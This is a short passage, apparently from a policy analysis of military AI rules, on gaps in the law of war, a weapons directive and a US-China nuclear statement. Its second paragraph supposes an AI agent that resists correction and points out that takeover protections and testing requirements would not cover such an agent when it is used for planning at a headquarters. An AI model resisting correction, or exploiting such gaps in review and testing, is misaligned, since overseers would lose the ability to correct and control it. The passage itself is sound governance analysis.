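The general law of war still applies to every row, but it does not specify how an army should test its software or how much time a reviewer needs. Both sets of rules cover weapons one at a time, so they do not address the escalation that can arise when two sides' systems react to each other. The American and Chinese statement on human control of nuclear decisions covers only the last stage of such a crisis.

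An AI agent that resists correction also does not fit these categories well. The directive's protections against takeover are aimed at "unauthorized parties", such as hackers, but the agent would be an authorised part of the system. If the agent were part of a weapon, the principle about deactivating systems that misbehave would apply, and testers would have to look for unexpected behaviour. If it drafted plans or passed on orders at a headquarters, the directive would require neither those tests nor a senior review before officers began to rely on it.
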